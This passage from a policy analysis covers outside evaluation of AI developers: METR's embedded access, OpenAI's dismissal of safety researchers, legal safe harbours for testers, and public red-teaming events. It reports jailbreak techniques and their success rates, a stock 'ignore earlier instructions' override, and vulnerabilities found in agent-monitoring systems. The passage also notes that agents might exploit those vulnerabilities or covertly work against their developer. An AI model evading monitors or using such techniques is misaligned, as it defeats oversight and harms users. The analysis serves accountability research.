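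Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, however, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had done so. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have avoided appearing in the public one, and readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and left. The companies with the worst results would have the strongest reason to withdraw, so the published findings may describe a better-behaved group than the one that joined.

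METR also accepted unmarked redactions in its May report. It noted a removal only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. But it gave readers a general assurance that, except where the report said otherwise, nothing important to the conclusions was missing. In November, METR told readers the reverse about its assessment of Anthropic. Someone checking METR's reasoning was probably better off with the May report, even though its redactions were less visible.

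Some of the restraint came from METR itself. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it acknowledged that this affected both the silent exit and its high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. That may be a reasonable concession to get four rivals to take part in the same exercise. But an official could not have learned from the report which of the four had the weakest controls, even though no contract required METR to leave that out.

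The report also drew on red teaming in the strict sense. A METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company did not know about. An Anthropic employee had started that collaboration separately. In October, METR announced that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities. Keeping an unrepaired vulnerability secret protects people as well as the company, because the agents or an outside attacker might exploit it.

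### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. In it he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would follow.

*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because the companies feared for their trade secrets. A person who knew about the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR published proposals that included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access.

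Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information, or model architecture. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents, or company practices. It could require narrowly defined redactions, and METR could publicly challenge these as long as it didn't reveal the redacted content.

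UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. The company compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But Anthropic agreed to METR's presence voluntarily, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

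METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. For now, SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its findings on these weapons, perhaps the subject on which a government would most want independent advice.

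The heavily redacted November assessment was separate from this arrangement. McCandlish said the work had begun well before the pledge, and Anthropic had a much broader right to redact it, covering any non-public information. Under the October terms, Anthropic might have had to leave in more of the evidence. It could probably still have removed details of a model's architecture, but staff surveys and headcounts don't obviously fall into any of the protected categories that UA.News lists. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator should show how narrowly Anthropic interprets those categories.

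### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on what employees are willing to say. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of that attack.

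Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Korbak believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

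Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI denied that it had fired anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company referred to a "significant breach of trust".

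Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the information it says the researchers mishandled. An employee who gives an evaluator more than an agreement allows has also broken a rule, even if the extra information would have been useful. But if Korbak is right that OpenAI never told him what he had done, his former colleagues can't know which conversations with METR are safe, and most would presumably say less. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that their dismissal was already having a chilling effect. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to support open discussion between those researchers and its own staff. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

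Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI has not cut METR off. METR published its joint test of OpenAI's monitoring systems two weeks later and was among the evaluators that signed new agreements with OpenAI in November.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI signed those agreements on 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire specialise in tools for understanding how models behave and what happens inside them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement at length, along with Apollo's account of its terms.

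Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will look for evidence that a model could covertly work against its developer, and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Their access includes unreleased models, saved versions of models from different stages of training, and relevant training data. METR will search for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR will decide what to investigate within that run and the agreed access. It has also reached preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

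Goodfire's assessment, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire's researchers will monitor and debug training, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he is glad the company is getting the help. Most of Goodfire's findings may well stop at step 1 of the five-step scale.

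Apollo plans to publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, as well as any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These terms would still allow a report much like METR's from November, which gives its conclusions with much of the evidence redacted.

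In September, Altman promised broader access than OpenAI now provides. Mowshowitz describes the promise as a commitment to evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI now gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, while at Anthropic it can examine risks and practices across the company. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies had signed at the end of September. It did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a retreat, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, and no law required it to let anyone in. Mowshowitz hopes the company will build on the pilot to deliver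 what Altman promised.

Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with staff. It may use such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells the team that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If Apollo can confirm this from logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but in the second case an official reading the report would learn only that something was missing, not that someone had switched off the monitor.

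## Testing without the developer's permission

Independent testers don't sign confidentiality agreements or give the developer the right to redact their reports. If the pharmacist from the earlier example had tested the chatbot at home after its release, she could have published the wrong dose it gave in Portuguese, or sent it to the medicines regulator, that same evening without asking the company.

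Researchers testing without the developer's permission have found many weaknesses in released models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists a wide range of jailbreaks, failures in languages with little training text, and ways to remove a model's safeguards by training it further through the developer's own service.

Although independent testers have this freedom, they can't examine an unreleased model, read internal records or interview staff, as METR did at Anthropic. When a commercial chatbot declines to answer, they often can't tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model refused, or the interface cut off the reply. The developer may also change the model before anyone repeats the test. Some researchers avoid these problems, and the risk of losing an account, by working on models they can download and run themselves, such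 as Meta's Llama 2.

Independent testers also lack protection. They accept the same terms of service as every other user, and those terms usually forbid the attacks they need to try.

### Account bans and unclear terms

Developers have a good reason to forbid jailbreaks, since criminals can use the same prompts as researchers, but enforcement has affected researchers too. By early 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can check very few of these cases.

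The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors. He and Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and Midjourney made it hard to open a new account by blocking credit cards and email addresses. Its terms also warned that if a user's copyright infringement cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

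Nobody can count the tests that researchers decided not to run. In informal conversations, colleagues told Longpre's team that they chose milder attacks, or worked with text instead of more provocative images, because they didn't know how a company would react. The team acknowledged that this sample left out anyone who had already given up. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of deterred research would greatly help the case for legal protection, which suggests that campaigners didn't have many.

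The evidence that the rules are unclear is stronger, because the rules are public. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They concluded that the terms would prohibit research into breaching a model's guardrails, whether or not the researcher called it red teaming. OpenAI required approval for national security uses, but they found no direct way to apply. They want developers to add a standard clause that permits genuine research under ethical oversight. Their comparison covers terms of service and usage policies, so a promise in a separate disclosure policy could still protect some of this work.

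### A promise not to sue or ban

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two kinds of safe harbour. Under the legal one, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. For that purpose, it would waive its terms of service and give up claims under two US laws: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

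The legal risk is hard to measure. Longpre's team points out that when the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. But OpenAI was defending itself against a copyright claim, not suing a safety researcher. The team's other examples come from conventional computer security, where companies have used both laws against researchers.

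Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but both reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company could use that right to withdraw protection from a tester whose findings embarrassed it. Longpre's team wanted a standard that researchers could later rely on in court. Protection would depend on what a person had done, so a criminal could not gain it merely by claiming to be doing research.

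The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. It is harder to run, since a developer can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal while an attack is under way. Longpre's team suggested that universities and non-profits could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. A developer could defeat this by accepting only a few friendly partners. Their other proposal was an appeals process with published criteria, under which the developer would reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

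Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). The leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the federation judged that few of them had kept that promise.

### Where to send a finding

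A tester who is safe from a lawsuit still has to know whom to tell about a flaw. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford HAI workshop that security testers have settled rules for this, while he just wrote a paper about an AI flaw and put it online. If other companies had built the flawed model into their products, it wasn't clear which of them he should warn.

In 2025, researchers from Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions proposed a shared system for reporting flaws in AI models. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts: a standard report form with rules of good conduct, safe harbours for people who use it, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports between companies and track what developers did about them. The centre matters because an attack that works on one model often works on others. Shayne Longpre,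 a lead author of both proposals, said that testers either emailed the developer and never heard of the flaw again or posted it on social media to shame the company, neither of which ensured a fix.

A later study supports much of this complaint. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Reporters were asked for up to 53 pieces of information in one system and seven in another. The study found little sign that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

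The team also built FLARE-AI, a tool that lets a tester fill in one form and send it to several developers, flaw databases and government agencies. The current version is a demonstration that can reach only a few organisations, according to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It also doesn't prepare reports in the format that particular regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, require. A version that reached more organisations could bring more findings to step 2 of the five-step scale.

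### What developers have changed

OpenAI made the clearest early change. After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but thought it was still unclear which activities OpenAI would protect.

Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that unlock Claude Fable 5's cyberattack abilities. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Testers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other companies about the same attack. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel excludes jailbreaks for chemical or biological weapons. Most developers' disclosure programmes exclude jailbreaks altogether.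 AI Frontiers thinks Anthropic had a strong incentive to act because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities within days of its launch.

HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has written a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* for other companies to adopt. Companies that adopt it promise to exempt good-faith AI research from restrictive terms of service and not to take legal action over it. Adoption is voluntary (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

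These are all changes to company policy, not law. OpenAI made its change in response to an argument about testing rather than a test result.

### Images that are illegal to make

No company can promise a researcher immunity from criminal law. To find out whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children, a tester has to try to generate one, and in some countries the attempt or the result is a crime. Even sending the image to the developer as evidence may be illegal. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems and credited only the AI Incident Database with guidance on such material.

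The British government proposed a remedy in November 2025. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained that companies were "legally blocked", or faced significant legal risk, if they tested whether a model could make this material. Developers therefore couldn't find out when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked. The Crime and Policing Bill already gave ministers power to authorise tests for child sexual abuse images. Hanson tabled amendments to extend that power to other material, such as advice on grooming children, and to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers could make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences.

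The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says those testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which handles reports of child abuse images online. The foundation's own data, included in the announcement, show that reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. These figures count material already in circulation, so they show that people were misusing AI but not which models would have failed a test.

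Longpre's team had recommended in 2024 that governments consider protecting this kind of red teaming by law. Hanson doesn't mention that proposal or any test, and he justified the change by saying that testers could hardly work at all. The government was adopting red teaming as a practice rather than acting on its findings. The protection covers only people whom ministers authorise, so a university researcher without authorisation could still be prosecuted. Nobody can use the defence until ministers make the regulations.

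### Grok and the regulators

Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women in photographs without their consent. Some of the resulting images showed children. Davidson and colleagues, citing Wired, put the number of images since 25 December at 20,000 or more. They write that the alarm appears to have come from users, not from xAI's internal checks.

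The research organisation AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and some may have been adults. Scant clothing doesn't prove that an image was illegal.

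The study's author, Paul Bouchaud, counted images that other people had requested, so the study was not red teaming. For a regulator, such a count has an advantage over a red-team result. A tester might use a photograph of herself to show that Grok could undress someone, but her test wouldn't show how many people this had happened to.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) attributes the investigation to "deeply concerning reports" that people were using Grok to make and share such images. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks, tried to keep illegal images from users and removed them quickly. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on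 the investigation.

The Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) describes new offences of making or supplying tools that create fake intimate images, and of supplying a chatbot that produces certain forbidden content. The Act also lets ministers make rules to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content. The spread of Grok's images may have strengthened support for these measures, since the technology secretary had said at the start of the year that the law on chatbots might need to change. But Hanson had tabled the testing amendments about six weeks before the images spread, so the images can't have prompted them.

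The European Commission ordered X in January to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Legislators then amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

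UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying Politico, links the ban to international outrage over Grok, whose images included a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he had decided to go after the technology itself because the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem through platforms. Legislators also had personal reasons to care. A German think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation, listed 50 members of the Parliament associated with pornographic deepfakes.

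Ofcom, Hanson and Lagodinsky all gave reasons for acting, and none mentioned a red-team test. The pressure came from images that real people had found of themselves or others, and from press coverage of those images. Officials referred simply to "reports", so the effect of victims' complaints is hard to separate from that of the press. Ofcom may have had the AI Forensics study in mind, but that study was one of many accounts of the same scandal.

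Independent testing therefore reaches step 2 in this case, since researchers can get there by publishing, as AI Forensics did with its count. The new UK offences and the EU ban are the kind of change step 4 requires, but they followed visible harm, and no test was cited at step 3. This is weak evidence that tests can't influence regulators, because the criminal law discouraged researchers from running the most relevant tests.

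The EU ban could create more demand for tests because it also covers services without sufficient protection against this misuse, as Entrevue explains. Officials will often need someone to attack a service to find out whether its protection is sufficient. Individuals and organisations can complain directly to the authorities, so an independent tester could send a finding to the AI Office without going through the developer. Enforcement is still incomplete. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still available, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce it.

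## Public red-teaming events held with government support

At a public red-teaming event, developers let outsiders they haven't hired test their models, often while government officials watch or help run the event. Officials can therefore learn of a finding the day someone makes it, before the company reviews it. Organisers of the best-known event, held in Las Vegas in 2023, said they would use the results to help shape public policy.

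### Two and a half days at DEF CON

The Biden administration announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) of 4 May that leading AI developers would let the public test their models that August at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. As quoted by the news site Rappler, the White House said the exercise would give "critical information to researchers and the public" and let companies fix the faults testers found.

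The event's organisers were AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that arranges public tests of AI. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said she and her colleagues had designed the tasks in equal partnership with the developers, the White House and civil society groups. They built the tasks around the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the White House science office. The office's director, Arati Prabhakar, tried some of the tasks at the event.

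The organisers' Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports 2,244 testers. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each tester had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 tasks as possible, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number or insist that an invented city exists. Judges then decided which submissions succeeded.

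ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* gives these success rates:

| What testers tried to get from the model | Successful submissions |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| "Overcorrection", such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise the majority | 40% |
| A claim that some group of people is less valuable than another | 24% |
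| An excuse for a human rights violation, such as forced child labour | 20% |

Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Testers had much more success with questions that contained a mistake. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when one tester asked how its position as the world's biggest producer affected the global economy, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs. The advice is useful to regulators because people make such mistakes without meaning to attack anything.

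The percentages are harder to use, since red teaming can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Even the number of attempts is unclear. ITPro Today reports a total of 2,702 submissions, but in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, Friedler, Singh and colleagues report more than 1,000 for each of the 21 tasks. That would be more than 21,000 submissions, which exceeds the 17,469 conversations the organisers recorded. The two sources are probably counting different things.

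A regulator could not have used the results against a particular company either, because the organisers' dataset didn't identify the developer behind each answer. Even with that information, comparing the models would have been unfair, because some developers supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces much of the organisers' final report, including these caveats. Staff from Google and Cohere co-wrote the organisers' report, and every partner, including the companies and the government, received it for review before publication. The authors say their analysis was independent.

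### What officials did with the results

The organisers had planned to publish a first paper with NIST in October 2023 on how the exercise put the Blueprint into practice. It is unclear whether that paper came out. They had promised the main report for February 2024 but released it at the start of April, nearly eight months after the event. Foreign Policy covered it on 3 April in *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). President Biden had signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, so its drafters could have had only preliminary results.

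The clearest official use of the event came even earlier. On 29 August 2023, less than three weeks after DEF CON, Mislove, an official in the White House science office, wrote a post about it titled *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023). According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the post, *White House Official Says External Red-Team Assessments of LLMs Could Improve AI* (2023), he thought outside red teaming could make developers more accountable. The post mostly supported the practice rather than using the findings.

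The organisers also planned to present the results to the United Nations that September, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (2023). The DEF CON findings reached step 3 of the five-step scale because Friedler and colleagues cited some of them in a policy brief. There is no clear evidence that the findings led to a new rule or changed an official decision.

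The following year's event at DEF CON was smaller and had no comparable White House partnership. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes it as "less flashy and more procedural", with all participants using test software from the UK government's institute. They tested one model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers took part, and a panel from OLMo's own safety programme decided which findings justified a change to the model's documentation. Testers received cash for showing that the documentation left out something the public needed to know. The 2024 findings therefore had a clear route to correction and publication (step 2), but the correction was to one developer's description of its own model.

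### An unpublished report on 139 ways past safeguards

NIST was more directly involved in a two-stage exercise in autumn 2024. The first stage was online and was part of a pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), the institute's programme for testing AI applications with people as well as fixed prompts. Any adult living in the United States could join. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025), a paper by the exercise's organisers and others, reports that 457 people enrolled.

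Testers tried to make one application spoil a television series, another suggest food that broke a user's dietary rules, and a third give false travel information, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Each of these seemingly trivial tasks stood in for something more serious. An application that can be made to reveal a spoiler may also fail to protect personal data or dangerous information.

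For the second stage, Humane Intelligence invited testers from among the 30 highest scorers to a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, on 24–26 October. Four companies had submitted AI-based office software, including tools that generate video or answer questions about documents. Two teams of testers had to attack the software and judge whether NIST's guide to generative AI risks was useful for planning such attacks. One tester, who has a doctorate in the humanities, described the event in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, and mentioned talking there with people from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House science office.

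The testers wrote a report that has not been published. The magazine WIRED first reported this in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the group of about 40 researchers had found 139 ways to get past the systems' safeguards. The blogger confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report documented their exploits and was never released.

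It is less certain why the report was held back. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The blogger points out that it was January 2025 and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. But a former NIST employee told WIRED that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. If so, the change of president can't be the whole explanation. The former employee also compared the situation with the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

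In July 2025, the new administration published an AI action plan that calls for the kind of red teaming described in the unpublished report on the government's own exercise in Arlington. The plan also tells NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion" from its risk management framework. Participants in Arlington had spent three days testing how well a companion to that framework worked in practice, and their conclusions might have helped with the revision.

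Kennedy and colleagues have since released a paper that describes both stages. They call the government partner in Arlington "undisclosed", although they thank "our colleagues at NIST" at the end. The paper explains who took part and what they attacked, but doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities or any examples. It doesn't mention the unpublished report.

NIST published its own account of the online pilot in November 2025. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the abstract by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. NIST (2025) scores three unnamed applications for risk on a scale of 0 to 10. Their red-teaming scores are 2.88, 3.55 and 3.39, but NIST warns against comparing them because each application had a different task. Readers can learn how NIST combines different kinds of test into one score, but because the applications are unnamed, they cannot tell whose product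 gave an allergic user a dangerous recipe. NIST also lists a manual for planning evaluations of the same type, dated September 2026, so the method did not end with the pilot.

Both stages reached step 2. The government received the Arlington findings almost immediately because a government body was a partner and officials attended, but only one figure and a few press reports are public. NIST published summary scores for the online stage.

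In a later, more open competition, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents with malicious instructions hidden in emails, websites or code. CAISI, the US government institute within NIST, helped analyse the results and published the main findings with several developers, Gray Swan and CAISI's UK counterpart. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 advanced models, and that each model was successfully attacked at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. CAISI will receive data from the competition and plans to use it to improve its own security measurements. This is a concrete government use of red-team data, but improving measurements is still short of making a rule, so these findings are also at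 step 2.

### Singapore's tests in fourteen countries' languages

In the earlier invented example, a chatbot gave a pharmacist safe advice in English and a dangerous dose in Portuguese. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital economy, has run two public exercises to look for gaps of this kind. It held the first in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, and testers from nine Asian countries looked for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages. According to a report from participants at the University of Tokyo (2024), IMDA named DEF CON as an important influence.

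In January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 countries spent three hours attacking simulated applications, each of which hid a secret piece of text. They did the same seven tasks in English and in a language of their own country. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), published that June, compares how often four techniques worked:

| Technique | English | Regional languages, average |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the request in wording the application may not recognise | 48% | 59% |
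| Changing the spelling or encoding of words | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as a technical task | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concluded that the applications were generally more vulnerable in regional languages. Its figures support this for the first two techniques, but they show almost no difference for the last, and appeals to politeness or authority worked better in English. In the most striking example, a single Cambodian tester needed 58 attempts to extract a secret in English and one in Khmer.

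The report also advises developers to repeat the same test many times, because an application that refuses once may leak the secret on the next try. It recommends red-teaming every language they support and involving native speakers in the safety work. This government advice is not binding, and there is no clear evidence that the results have entered Singapore's separate testing guidance. Kennedy and colleagues, who include an IMDA employee, write that the 2024 exercise produced useful data for building benchmarks and identified areas that the government "is actively pursuing", but they don't name a document that resulted.

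The 2026 challenge reached step 3, since a government agency, IMDA, cited the findings in its own advice. The 2024 exercise has reached step 2, with a published report. Even for 2026, it would be hard to show that the findings changed the advice, because IMDA also cites earlier academic research on weak safeguards in languages other than English and could have based much of the same advice on that. But IMDA published the findings and the advice together within five months, and representatives of government institutes in France and South Korea observed the challenge, as IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) records. Other governments can therefore use the results without relying on a leak.

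### Why a public test can't be a seal of approval

Friedler and colleagues, who sent observers to DEF CON, warn against treating such an event as proof that a model is safe. A clean result covers only the tests that people ran, so 2,000 failed attempts to extract a credit card number would not show whether the same model gives fair advice on loans.

The organisers at DEF CON had also fixed all 21 tasks beforehand. Testers could find new ways to cause a known kind of failure, but they had no way to report a kind that wasn't listed. Some participants told the observers that this wasn't really red teaming.

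Friedler and colleagues also say that red teaming works best when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, and fixed tasks make that easier. An open search would find more unexpected results but also cause more disagreement about whether they matter. Judging is difficult even with narrow tasks. In one set of assessments from the ARIA pilot, which covered ordinary use as well as attacks, NIST's annotators found a broken guardrail 185 times and none 445 times, and couldn't decide 111 times. The tasks involved television spoilers, recipes and travel plans. Fairness, which Friedler and colleagues give as an example of a contested standard, would be much harder to judge.

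The brief recommends that governments and companies use red teaming alongside other checks, including outside audits, assessments of a system's likely effects on people, and public consultation. It also recommends that outsiders have open access to the system under test, that organisers say plainly what their exercise can't assess, and that whoever is responsible for the system have staff and money ready to deal with the findings before testing starts. Friedler and colleagues don't think even good red teaming would make up for missing regulation, because people also need enforceable rights and a say in how the technology affects them.

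The organisers accept much of this. Humane Intelligence's researchers told Foreign Policy that public red teaming is no substitute for other interventions, and Kennedy and colleagues write that it is "not a silver bullet". They also cite *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a later report by Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, among the calls for developers to add public testing to their wider evaluations.

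The argument for public events is that they find problems a company's own staff would miss. Developers tend to test for the harms on their own lists, their teams may have too little variety of background, and general lists of harms fit some countries badly. An exercise open to a whole nation brings in people who know the local language and customs. A public partner also gives civil society more influence over what gets tested and gives smaller companies help they couldn't otherwise afford. The Khmer result is good evidence for the value of knowing the local language, since an English-speaking team would not have found it.

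That defence answers a complaint about who does the testing, but not the fourth recommendation, which concerns what happens afterwards. Kennedy and colleagues describe no commitment by the companies in Arlington to fix the flaws the testers found, or by the government partner to publish the report. A promise, made before testing began, to publish it by a set date would have taken the organisers little effort and made the report much harder to suppress.

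## Testing by government institutes
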